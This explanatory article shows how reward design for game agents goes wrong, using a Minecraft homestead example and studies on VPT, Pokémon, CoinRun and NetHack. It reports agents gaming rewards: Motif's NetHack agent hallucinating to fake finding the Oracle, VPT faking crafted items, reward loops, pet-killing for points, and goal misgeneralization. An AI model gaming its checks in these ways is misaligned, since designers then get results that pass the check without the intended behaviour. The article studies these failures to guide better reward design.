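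For single videos, the correlation between the model's marks and people's was 0.78 for progress and 0.63 for creativity. Between two people, it was 0.83 and 0.69, so the model agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable judge of a house's appearance but a poor way to check the crops, because a trampled plant may be off camera or appear only between the sampled frames, while the game's own data would record it.

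Scoring an agent on many tasks can also show how training on a narrow reward affects its other skills. Zheng and colleagues tested VPT, the agent that learned from videos, before and after reinforcement learning to obtain diamonds. Its progress score for making a crafting table from scratch rose from 0.30 to 0.90, while its average navigation score fell from 0.75 to 0.54.

### A test for neglect

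A low measure can mean that the agent neglects a component or that it can't do any better. Three versions of the agent help to tell these apart:

1. Train one on the component alone. Its result is the *ceiling*.
2. Train one on the whole goal without that component. Its result is the *floor*.
3. Train one on the whole goal, and see where its result falls between the two.

All three should use the same learning method, number of steps and test worlds. The share of the possible gain that the agent achieved is:

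share = (combined − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the homestead agent's food is in range on 20% of steps when food isn't in the goal, 90% when food is the whole goal, and 27% when the goal has all five components. The share is (27 − 20)/(90 − 20), or a tenth. The agent is neglecting food, since it could do far better and including food in the goal has barely changed its behaviour. These figures and the other rows in this table are invented.

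| Component | Floor | Ceiling | Combined | Share | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep fed | 20% | 90% | 27% | 10% | Neglect |
| Use the shelter | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% | The agent can't learn it yet |
| Leave crops alone | 30% | 100% | 86% | 80% | Mostly achieved |
| Explore | 60% | 64% | 62% | 50% | The other components already lead to exploring |

This is a working procedure, not an established standard, and has several weak points. The ceiling can be too low because some components are harder to learn alone. An agent rewarded only for sleeping in its own shelter may never discover how to build one, while an agent with other goals gathers wood, which brings it closer to building a shelter. If the combined agent beats the ceiling, this has probably happened. The owner can then try training with a very large weight on the component, or with a stronger learning method, and use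 the best result as the ceiling.

The ceiling can also be unrealistically high, since an agent with only one component can spend all its time on it. If the floors are 0, the all-rounder at (4, 4) achieves 40% of the possible gain on both exploring and building, yet it may still be the best compromise available. A share well below 100% is therefore normal. A share suggests neglect only if it is near zero and the gap between floor and ceiling is wide.

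The floor has to come from an agent that is pursuing the rest of the goal, and a random agent is a poor substitute. In Crafter, for example, a random agent woke safely from sleep far more often than the novelty-seeking agent RND did.

Finally, the test takes many training runs. Five components need five ceilings, five floors and one combined agent, which comes to 55 runs if each is trained five times. Testing only the components whose scores look low takes fewer runs. For a language-model agent, the owner can change the instruction instead of training again, which takes much less compute.

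### Episode length, number of runs and spread

Test episodes have to be long enough for each component to show up. In Crafter, a sapling takes many hundreds of steps to become food. The Craftax-Classic agent that collected diamonds in 35% of episodes survived for a median of 632 steps, and only five of its 10,000 test episodes reached the 10,000-step limit. A component that needs 1,000 steps would be missing from most of this agent's episodes because the agent died first. Some failures of language-model agents also appear only late in a run.

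Counts such as deaths depend on how much the agent plays. When Xie and colleagues paused the game while the agents were thinking, GPT-6 Astra's deaths fell from 2.9 to 0.8 per run. But much less game time passed in the paused runs, and its deaths per hour of game time only fell from 7.4 to 6.9. Giving up early can also make an agent's death count misleadingly low. GPT-6 Astra had the fewest deaths in real time partly because it ended its runs early, and Xie and colleagues attribute its low scores to this too. The owner should report how long each run lasted with the other results.

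Testing one trained agent in 10,000 episodes measures that agent very precisely, but training again with a different random seed might produce an agent with different habits. Hafner used ten training runs per method, as did Matthews and colleagues, and five to eight is common in the 2026 papers. *ASIWorld* has one run per agent and *LiveCraft* has one per task and setting, so a surprising preference in either could be due to chance. Measuring rare events also takes many episodes. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance of seeing no successes in 100 episodes.

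An average over runs can also hide a split between them. If five of ten agents always build a shelter and five never do, the average is 50%, the same as if all ten built one half the time. Many papers give the *standard error*, which measures the uncertainty in the average. It shrinks as runs are added, so it is a poor measure of how much individual runs differ. In the split example it is about 17 points, which a reader could easily mistake for ordinary noise.

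The order of the calculation matters for the same reason. Suppose half the runs master 11 of Crafter's achievements and the other half master the other 11. Averaging the success rates across runs first gives 50% for every achievement and a Crafter score of 50, although each agent scores only 9. Hafner avoids this by calculating a score for each run and then averaging the scores. The homestead's owner will end up with one of these agents, so they should look at the results of every run.

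## Finding out why a trained agent neglects a part

Comparing the combined agent with its floor and ceiling can show the homestead's owner that the agent neglects food, but not why. The owner needs to know why before changing anything, because a larger reward for food does not help an agent that has never gotten any. Neglecting food can also maximize the weighted sum, in which case nothing went wrong in training. Otherwise, these are the main causes to check.

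| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Other rewards are larger or come more often | One or two components supply nearly all of the return | Retrain with one reward removed or rescaled |
| The consequence comes too late | The agent reacts to hunger but never prepares for it | Retrain with a higher discount factor |
| The agent never gets through the first steps | The event's count stays at zero throughout training | Start games with the first steps already done |
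| The agent dies before the situation arises | It copes by day, fails at night and has few recorded steps at night | Start games at night |
| Earlier training left a habit | The agent acts much as it did before the new training | Start from a different agent |
| Two things always coincide in training | The component looks fine in training and fails in a slightly different world | Separate the two things in a test world |

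### Three experiments in Minecraft

A team in Algoverse, an AI research programme, ran three experiments in which most of these causes come up. All three started from versions of VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft agent.

| Experiment | What earned or lost points | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and exploration | Staying alive and finding new places; penalties for damage and death | The agent explored, avoided monsters, drowning and falls, and behaved differently at night |
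| Iron sword in five phases | The materials needed at each phase; penalties for death and for each step taken | No meaningful progress: the agent kept to its old behaviour or wandered at random |
| Item collecting | 1 point for common items such as wood, 5 for items such as coal, 25 for rare materials | The agent gathered items well but kept dying from hunger or at night |

The third reward included nothing for eating, sheltering or avoiding damage. A dead agent collects nothing, so the team wanted to find out whether the agent would learn to survive anyway.

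The evaluation was limited. The team describes the survival agent's improvement over VPT in general terms, without death rates, and says it had no time to check exhaustively for misaligned behaviour. It also changed the reward and the time of day when games began, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The experiments are more useful for identifying possible causes of the problem than for proving which ones were responsible.

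### Rewards that are too small or too rare

The survival experiment used these rewards. The last column converts them into new areas.

| Event | Reward | Worth in new areas |
|---|---|---|
| Staying alive for one step | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Entering a new area of 4 × 4 blocks | 2 | 1 |
| Taking x points of damage | −2x | −x |
| Finding a new biome, such as a desert | 100 | 50 |
| Dying | −300 | −150 |

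The agent earns 2 points for staying alive for 10,000 steps, a little over eight minutes of play, and the same for walking a few blocks into a new area. The reward for staying alive is therefore almost irrelevant, and nearly all the incentive to survive comes from the penalties and from the exploration rewards that a dead agent misses.

A component's contribution to the return depends on both the size of its reward and how often the agent receives it. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) varied both in a game where the player explores a large map, trains creatures and fights battles. Their agent earned 2 points for each event, such as beating a trainer or advancing the story, and 0.005 for each new map square. It also earned points for healing its creatures and raising their levels. An early milestone is beating Brock, the first gym leader.

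| Reward per new square | New squares per game | Points from squares | Events per game | Games in which it beat Brock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0 | 13 | 0% |
| 0.005 | 4,275 | 21 | 52 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 3,284 | 164 | 16 | 4% |

With the largest exploration reward, the agent earned about 164 points per game from exploring and at most 33 from events. It avoided battles and even menus to save steps for walking. But it covered fewer squares than the agent with the middle reward, probably because beating Brock opens up more of the map and each completed event made the game longer. Giving one component too much reward can therefore make the agent worse at that component as well as the others.

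An agent may also neglect a reward it can collect only once in favor of one it can collect repeatedly. When Pleines and colleagues started the agent with a creature called Bulbasaur, it learned to prolong battles almost endlessly, earning healing rewards throughout. It healed 399 times per game, compared with 13 for the standard agent, and never reached the next city. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical account of such cases. Even a slight reward for a mere means can cause severe misalignment if the agent can get it often and states with high reward come up rarely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same risk in training language models to use tools. Points for good habits are often easier to earn than the point for a correct answer, so correctness declines.

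Removing one reward at a time shows which components depend on their own reward. When Pleines and colleagues removed the reward for levels, the agent's strongest creature reached about level 27, the same as before, because battles raised its level anyway. When they removed the reward for visiting new squares, the agent stayed close to its starting point. Results varied widely between the five training runs of each version.

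Training can also favour a component for reasons these totals don't show. A *gradient* is the direction in which training would change the policy's parameters to increase a reward, and each component has its own. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) detects conflict between two components by multiplying their gradients entry by entry and adding the products. If the sum is negative, improving one component can make the other worse.

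Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients are (3, −1) for exploring and (−1, 1) for food. Their dot product is −3 − 1 = −4, which is negative, so the gradients conflict. Adding them gives an update of (2, 0), which improves performance on exploring and worsens it on food.

Exploring dominates the update here because its gradient is larger, but that doesn't mean it has more room to improve. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that larger gradients tended to go with larger learning gains within a task, but not across tasks. That evidence comes from language models, and the conflict test comes from work on robots, so neither shows how common the problem is in games. The homestead's owner could still use the test, because the rewards for the five components are separate.

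### Consequences that come too late

Discounting quickly shrinks the very large death penalty in the survival experiment. As an illustration, the table uses a discount factor of 0.999, the value OpenAI used when training VPT with rewards.

| Steps until death | Time in the game | What the −300 counts for now |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 seconds | −246 |
| 2,000 | 100 seconds | −41 |
| 13,000 | Nearly 11 minutes, about the time from dawn to dark | −0.0007 |

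A death 2,000 steps ahead weighs less than half as much as finding a new biome now. At dawn, a death the following night weighs practically nothing. The agent can still learn to run for cover at dusk, but it has almost no incentive to spend the morning gathering wood for a shelter.

Pleines and colleagues found that when the agent could choose its first creature, it consistently chose Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Charmander was one step closer, and picking any creature earned points at once. With their discount factor of 0.997, delaying a 2-point reward by one step reduces its value by 0.006 points. A 2-point reward for beating Brock 3,000 steps later is worth only 0.0002 points at the moment of choosing, so saving one step is worth about 25 times as much.

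In versions without the healing reward, which avoid the distortion described earlier, agents that started with Charmander beat Brock almost as often as those that started with Squirtle, but took more than twice as many steps on average (11,694 versus 5,497).

An agent may ignore a distant consequence because of discounting or because it lacks the skill to deal with it. To find out which, the homestead's owner can start some training games shortly before dark, with wood already in the agent's inventory. If the agent learns to build a shelter in those games but never prepares one in a full day, discounting is the likely cause.

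### First steps that never happen

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the agent sometimes does. If a shelter requires four steps in a row, and the agent takes each by chance once in 100 attempts, it will complete all four about once in 100 million attempts. Increasing the shelter reward will hardly help if the agent never receives it.

OpenAI's experiments with VPT show that what an agent learns depends heavily on where it starts. An agent starting from random behaviour never learned to collect logs reliably. One that had first learned from videos got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces, but never learned to smelt iron. One that had also trained on videos of the first few minutes of play made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games. All three received the same rewards for items, so the rewards can't explain the differences.

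Pleines and colleagues' agents all failed at the same obstacle, a small tree blocking the way to the third gym. To get past it, an agent must catch a suitable creature, find an item that teaches the creature to cut, use that item through the menus and then cut the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of these steps.

Counting how many agents complete each step can show where they fail. Of the Pokémon agents in one version, 71% reached the house where a character called Bill needs help, but only 19% completed his quest. The quest takes three actions in the right order, and leaving the house early resets them. Of the agents whose network could remember earlier steps, 49% reached Bill's city and 48% completed the quest. Memory therefore seems to have been the first group's problem, and a larger reward would probably not have solved it.

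A penalty can also prevent the agent from ever trying the first step. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested this in a grid game with an invisible path. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the end, and in a second version it also loses 1/128 of a point for each wrong step. An agent that knows the path loses nothing, so the best policy is the same in both versions.

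All six network types tested nevertheless fell to a 0% success rate with the penalty. The agents learned to stay on squares they knew were safe until time ran out. A bonus for visiting new places brought the best type back to 58%, close to the 63% it reached with the bonus and no penalty. A second kind of bonus worked equally well even though it was only 0.3 times the penalty per step, so the bonus didn't need to outweigh the penalty. But a network without memory still failed almost every time.

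In a second game, a similar penalty caused no collapse, because the agent had nowhere to wait without being penalized. Minecraft has plenty of such places, so on the homestead, a penalty for trampled crops could keep the agent away from all farmland before it has learned to grow its own food. The signs would be very few penalties, full-length games and no progress on food.

### Situations the agent rarely lives to see

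The Algoverse team noticed that its training would give the agent too little practice at night. Monsters appear after dark, so agents die more often then, and the usual training setup restarts a dead agent in daylight.

Suppose a day lasts 12,000 steps and a night 10,000. An agent that never dies spends 45% of its time in the dark. One that usually dies after 1,000 steps of darkness and restarts at dawn gets 12,000 steps of daylight for every 1,000 of night, so only 8% of its experience is at night. It therefore gets little practice at surviving the dark and keeps dying there.

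To counter this, the team started 70% of games at a random time of night and 30% at a random time of day. Games that start at night tend to end sooner, so night still makes up less than 70% of the agent's experience. With the same invented figures, and assuming the agent never dies by day, the share of night steps rises from 8% to about 27%. It would rise further as the agent learned to survive longer.

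*Connect the Dots* (2026), a study of language-model training, explains why such an imbalance can matter even when the agent can tell the situations apart. It analyses a simple learner that faces two situations requiring different actions. When the two are equally common, the learner comes to choose entirely by situation. When one is more common, the learner develops a general preference for that situation's action, which can override the evidence in the rarer situation for a long time. In the same way, a homestead agent could learn to keep exploring after sunset even though it can see that it is dark.

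VPT may have had this bias before the Algoverse team started. OpenAI's reward training used games of 12,000 steps, which end at about sunset if they begin at dawn. Starting games at night was a sensible response, but the team did not test it separately from the new reward.

### Habits from earlier training

The iron-sword experiment should have suited VPT, since an iron sword needs many of the same materials as a diamond pickaxe. The team split the task into five phases, each rewarding different materials, and started each phase with the agent from the previous one. Across a wide range of training settings, the agent either kept its earlier behaviour or got worse and wandered at random.

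The team suggests that VPT contains a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned process that searches for ways to achieve its own goal. On this account, VPT's inner goal is to imitate its earlier behaviour, and this goal overrides the new rewards. But an agent that training has barely changed would also act as it did before, so this result alone is not evidence of an inner goal.

The strength of a training penalty could explain the results more simply. To preserve old skills, the Algoverse team penalised the agent when its action probabilities differed from those of the previous phase's agent. OpenAI used a similar penalty and reported that a high setting stopped VPT from learning the new reward, while a low one failed to protect its skills. Without the penalty, VPT never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The problems with the high and low settings closely resemble the two outcomes the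 Algoverse team saw, although the team doesn't say which settings led to which outcome.

The agent may also have had far too little practice. The team reports 10,000 steps per phase in ten parallel games. If each game ran for that long, the agent had about 83 minutes of play per phase. By comparison, OpenAI's reward training lasted more than 230,000 hours. OpenAI also reduced its penalty gradually over about 4,000 rounds of training, and a short run leaves little time for such a gradual reduction.

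The curriculum's other penalties may have made the problem worse. The agent lost 0.1 points per step and 50 for dying. At a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that never finds a rewarded item would lose about 100 points by staying alive, so it does better to die quickly if death ends the game. The team doesn't report this behaviour, but the penalties give a struggling agent little incentive to keep searching.

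The survival experiment is the best evidence against a fixed inner goal, because a version of VPT changed its behaviour in response to new rewards. It may have succeeded where the sword experiment failed because its rewards were easier to earn. The agent can enter a new area by accident within seconds, but needs a long series of correct actions to get iron. The team says that the agent was very unlikely to stumble on the behaviours that the sword required. Insufficient exploration explains both results, including the change in behaviour that a fixed inner goal can't explain.

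The item-collecting result can also be explained by the reward, which made staying alive only moderately valuable. At a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that collects one common item every 100 steps can expect about 10 points from all its future items, less than half the value of a single rare one. This explanation is less dramatic than the team's suggestion that some complex behaviours are "effectively unlearnable" by standard reinforcement learning without demonstrations or carefully divided rewards.

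The team adds that its starting agent could not manage food. The original video-trained VPT sometimes hunted animals and ate berries, so later training for the pickaxe may have weakened those skills. The team could check this by repeating the experiment from the video-trained version. DreamerV2 also built shelters in Crafter without a specific reward for doing so, but it lost points whenever it lost health.

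VPT has strong habits. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, report that it almost always begins by walking to the nearest tree and chopping four logs. When they gave it enough logs to make a crafting table, it once dropped them and went off to chop trees. But the researchers needed more than 500 further attempts to see this again, and in most of those attempts it used the logs and carried on. VPT usually departed from its habits when the situation changed, so a single episode is weak evidence of what drives it.

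A better test for an inner goal would block the agent's usual way of reaching it. An agent that pursues the goal should find another route, while an agent acting only from habit should repeat the old actions or act aimlessly. The Algoverse team did not run such a test.

### Two things that always go together

If the homestead agent's shelter stands at the agent's starting point in every training game, "go indoors at dusk" and "return to the start at dusk" earn the same reward, and the agent may learn the second. If the owner later moves the shelter, an agent that learned the second goal will still find its way back to the start, where there is no longer a shelter.

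Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. *Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The reward was correct throughout, which distinguishes this problem from reward hacking.

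The agent had no reason to learn about the coin because moving right worked every time in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in a larger share of levels reduced it further.

Including a few training levels where the coin has moved may not always be enough to teach an agent to pursue it. If going right fails in 1% of levels, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 1% of its average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralization can therefore survive training that comes close to the highest average reward. It proposes minimising the largest *regret*, the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one. An agent that ignores the coin has a large regret in levels where the coin has moved, however rare they are. In grid worlds, methods that choose training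 levels by regret were more robust than random variation, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

The two things don't have to coincide perfectly. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests, each of which needed a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way for keys it couldn't use. In a household with several locked storerooms, the same behavior might look like neglect of the storerooms, but the cause would be that keys were scarce in training.

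The agent's own predictions can help find the cause. Many learning methods train a *value estimate*, a prediction of the return from the current situation. In CoinRun, this estimate was high near the end of the level, and adding or removing the coin made no noticeable difference to it. The owner could compare similar scenes with and without a shelter in the same way. *RIDGE* (2026), a method for game agents with one reward for exploring and another for surviving, trains a separate value estimate for each reward. The owner could then see which estimates don't change when the shelter is added or removed.

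However, the value estimate doesn't always match what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent's value estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, but when they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it every time. So the owner also needs to test the agent's behaviour.

VPT provides a case closer to the homestead. Jucys and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and kept it from moving away. In roughly 30% of games, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. In ordinary villages, VPT also sometimes attacked villagers under leaves, but they ran away and it stopped attacking. In VPT's training, something brown and still under leaves was nearly always a tree, so it could do well without learning to tell villagers from tree trunks.

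Measuring such a risk takes more than one trained agent. *MultiSTEVE-1s* presents 140 versions of VPT, all trained to follow instructions, using the same method and settings but different randomness. The versions were similarly good at the tasks they had trained on, but in one test, one version killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50% of the time.

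## Checking that the parts do not produce unwanted behaviour together

An agent that trains on all the components of a goal can misbehave even if each component has a sensible reward. Training on one reward may give the agent the skills to exploit a flaw in another. The agent may also neglect other components if it can earn one reward repeatedly. Testing each component separately can miss both problems.

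### A hallucinated oracle

The best-known example comes from NetHack, where *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) combined a reward built from a language model's preferences with rewards for particular tasks.

On 10 to 20% of its screens, NetHack shows a short text message such as "The door opens." The researchers collected messages from another agent's games and showed them in pairs to Llama 2, a language model from 2023. The model chose the better message of each pair or declined to choose. The researchers then trained a small network to score each message in line with these choices, and used the score as the reward. They set the lower half of the rewards to zero and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game. The second appearance of a message therefore earned an eighth as much as the first.

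One task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The agent earned 50 points for getting next to the Oracle and no points for moving towards it beforehand.

| Reward in training | Result on the Oracle task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | The agent never found the Oracle and learned nothing |
| Language model's reward only | The agent explored and survived well, but never found the Oracle |
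| Sum of the two | The agent completed the task in about 30% of games |

Dharna and colleagues give the last figure as 40%, but about 30% is the original paper's number. No earlier agent had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations. When the researchers watched the games, however, they saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It did this instead:

1. It survived for thousands of turns until a monster called a yellow mold appeared.
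2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which makes the player hallucinate.
3. It stood beside another monster without attacking it. To a hallucinating player, monsters look like random other creatures.
4. Eventually the monster looked like the Oracle, and the program declared the task complete.

The program checked only whether a character next to the agent *appeared* to be the Oracle, not whether the Oracle was really there or which level the agent was on.

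A NetHack player questioned the 30% figure online. The game has about 385 types of monster, so the agent would need about 137 turns beside a monster for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive that long. The player wondered whether the program accepted any character drawn as "@", a symbol that about 80 monsters share. One of the paper's lead authors checked and replied that it accepted only the Oracle, but that the agent had found that pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearances without using up a turn. The agent could therefore press Enter repeatedly without giving the monster a chance to attack, which takes the exploit even further from what the task's designers wanted.

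Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that rewards that produce acceptable behaviour separately produce unacceptable behaviour together. In this case, one of the two rewards was faulty from the start, but the fault did no harm when the agent trained on the task reward alone because the agent was too weak to find it. With the language model's reward added, the agent learned to survive long enough to exploit the fault.

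The same thing could happen on the homestead. Suppose the agent gets the shelter reward whenever it is inside a closed space with a roof and a door. An agent trained only on shelter may never build anything, so the rule looks harmless. If the agent is also rewarded for exploring, it learns to reach the village, walks into a villager's house and collects the shelter reward there.

Klissarov and colleagues also tested a corrected task, in which finding the Oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent with both rewards still succeeded in some games, though less often. The researchers also changed the agent's behaviour by accident when they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 while keeping nearly the same meaning. The resulting agent went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximise the game's score.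 An owner who changes a few words in such a prompt needs to repeat the tests, even if the first version passed.

Adding rewards can also make an exploit less attractive. OpenAI's VPT agent found a way to make an item, such as a crafting table, appear in its Minecraft inventory without crafting it, by clicking on the recipe and closing the inventory too early. The agent got the reward even though the item was useless. According to Dharna and colleagues, a version with more practice at the first few minutes of play did not use this exploit. Its designers suspect that it was better at making real tools. Once an agent can earn the later rewards, which require a real crafting table, it loses more than it gains by making a fake one.

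### Farming the score

NetHack's own score adds together parts that each look reasonable, including points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. The 2021 competition showed that an agent can score well by staying near the top of the dungeon. Weak monsters keep appearing even on the first level, so the agent can keep earning points there without facing the deeper monsters that could end its game.

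*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* notes that an agent that maximised the score perfectly would never win, because there are always more points to collect. Human players often do the opposite and kill as few monsters as possible, since a low experience level reduces the chance of meeting dangerous ones later. Experts can even win with a deliberately low score, according to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026). That paper still trains its agent on the score, but measures progress separately, using a metric from BALROG, a set of game tests for language models. The metric uses records of human games to estimate how likely a player at the agent's experience level and dungeon depth is to win.

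Such a measure changes too rarely to train an agent from scratch. In 2026, *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* therefore proposed a reward for each map tile the agent sees for the first time. The map is finite, so an agent that has seen a whole level must go elsewhere to earn more. In theory, it would eventually reach the game's final area, where a single bonus for winning could complete the goal. Agents with this reward got significantly further, though the proposal gives no figures.

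Matthews and colleagues adopted the new reward for their hierarchical NetHack agent. A simpler agent they trained with it entered a side branch called the Gnomish Mines in fewer than half its games, probably because it always went down and never returned for an entrance it had missed. A finite reward stops the farming, but the agent may still skip parts of the game.

The score had another side effect that a designer might not think to measure. NetHack players start with a pet, and Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on the score killed theirs 99.4% of the time, because this earned points and the pet might otherwise have taken some of their kills. Agents trained only on the language model's reward killed their pet 33.4% of the time, although this figure varied widely, and they still achieved a higher score.

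### Loops from helpful rewards

A *shaping reward* is an extra reward that guides learning towards something else the designer wants. Suppose the homestead's owner wants the agent to light its building site so that monsters don't interrupt the work. The agent earns 1 point for placing a torch and loses nothing for removing one, so it can place and remove the same torch all game, as it could with the plank in the earlier example. This loop earns 1 point every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth about 50 points, more than the one-off reward of 20 for finishing the shelter.

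Several games have produced loops like this. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there instead of finishing the race. It caught fire and hit other boats, but scored 20% more than human players on average. In StarCraft II, agents earned points for damaging enemies and their shields. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agents learned to let the shields grow back so that they could damage them again. Both rewards look safe unless one considers that the game replaces the targets and restores the shields.

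The owner could reward each torch only once. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a one-time bonus stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but it can still change which behaviour is best. For example, the agent might delay building the shelter to place every torch it can make. Rewards on every step are worse because they can make it worthwhile to put off finishing a task.

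Motif sets a softer limit by dividing the reward by the number of appearances. When Klissarov and colleagues removed this division, the agent got stuck in endless loops. The language model favoured picking up armour and weapons, but the agent had no action for this in that version of the game.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

*Potential-based shaping* removes the profit from loops by taking points back when the agent undoes its progress. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward:

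F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is the number of torches in place, the loop works out as follows.

| Step | Simple bonus | F with γ = 1 | F with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a torch (potential goes from 0 to 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Remove it (potential goes from 1 to 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total, with the second step discounted | 1 | 0 | 0.99 − 0.99 = 0 |

With γ = 1, any loop cancels, because the sum includes each state's potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For a loop through states A, B and C:

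[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

With γ below 1, a loop of L steps that starts and ends in state s leaves a remainder of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s). The remainder is zero in the table because the agent started with no torches. If it had started with ten and removed and replaced one, it would have lost about 0.2 points. If the potential is negative, the remainder is a small gain, which the agent can earn even by standing still.

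That gain doesn't make waiting worthwhile. Suppose the potential is −1 when the agent is one step from home and 0 at home. Going home at once earns 1. Waiting for one step first earns 0.01, and going home then earns 1 discounted to 0.99, so the total is still 1. Over a game of T steps, all the potentials in between cancel:

total discounted shaping reward = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero when the game ends, this total depends only on where the agent started. Single steps, and even whole loops, can earn a positive shaping reward, but looping can't raise the total. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people sometimes say a loop earns no shaping reward, which is too strong.

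Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that if the designer assumes nothing about how the game works or what it rewards, no other kind of added reward for moving between states is guaranteed to do this, apart from rescaling the original reward. To preserve the guarantee when a game ends, designers usually set the potential to zero at that point.

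This also means that torches still in place at the end add nothing to the agent's total. Potential-based shaping therefore works if the owner wants torches only because they help with the shelter. If the owner wants a well-lit home for its own sake, lighting should be a component with its own reward.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem shows that this kind of shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, so any mistakes in that reward remain. If the reward omits the villagers' crops, or if the agent can keep collecting it without achieving the goal, the shaping won't help. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn faster or avoid dangerous mistakes while learning.

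Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this in two small grid games. The agent had to cross a line of wall or lava through a single opening, and could see only the area around itself. It earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal. Two of the shaping rewards were potential-based, one using the straight-line distance to the goal and the other using the length of the shortest walkable path. A third gave a bonus when the straight-line distance shrank and no penalty when it grew. The table gives averages over ten training runs with the larger of two fields of view.

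| Added reward | Final success, wall | Final success, lava | Early training games that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential, straight line | 97% | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential, walkable path | 98% | 93% | 28.9% |
| Simple bonus | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |

None of the 20 runs with the simple bonus learned either task. Moving back and forth between two cells earned about 2 points in total, more than reaching the goal. The straight-line potential used the same distances without this problem, but it didn't help the agent find the opening. The path potential helped in the lava game because it led the agent through the gap.

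The extra deaths occurred because the potential was minus the distance to the goal but became zero when the agent died. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned about 0.5 points, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Dying never increased the total reward for a game, since the total shaping reward was the same and the agent lost the goal reward. But an agent early in training does not yet know this. On the homestead, a potential of minus the distance from home would similarly give the agent a large immediate reward for dying far away.

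Loops also appeared with correct shaping. In the wall game with the smaller field of view, 3 of 10 runs with the path potential never learned and went round in circles, while all 10 runs without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward for standing still was the cause, so they raised the potential by a constant to turn that reward into a small penalty. Two of 10 runs still failed, and the cause is unknown. Both failure counts are small, but they are a good reason to keep an unshaped agent for comparison.

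### Means treated as ends

The earlier warning about slight rewards for a mere means comes from a formal argument in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The paper distinguishes the *reward* of a state, which is what the owner gets from it directly, from its *value*, which also counts what the agent can achieve from there. A pile of planks has little reward but a high value, because it can become a shelter. A reward function *conflates* the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals:

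(1 − β) × reward + β × value

Here β is above 0 and at most 1. The paper's example has three states. The agent normally starts in the *common state*, which has a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. It then reaches the *means*, which has a reward of −1, and can either stay there or move on to the *end*, which has a large reward. From the end, it returns to the common state.

Suppose the end is worth 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step it tries. The designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1.

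| Behaviour | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round to the end | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

The agent that maximises the mistaken reward stays at the means forever, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. The paper proves that this happens for any fixed minimum β, however small, if the end's reward is large enough and the common state is slow enough to leave. The proof covers only this example, but the authors expect similar failures wherever the agent can't reach the best states often but can easily return to a state that is useful only as a step towards them.

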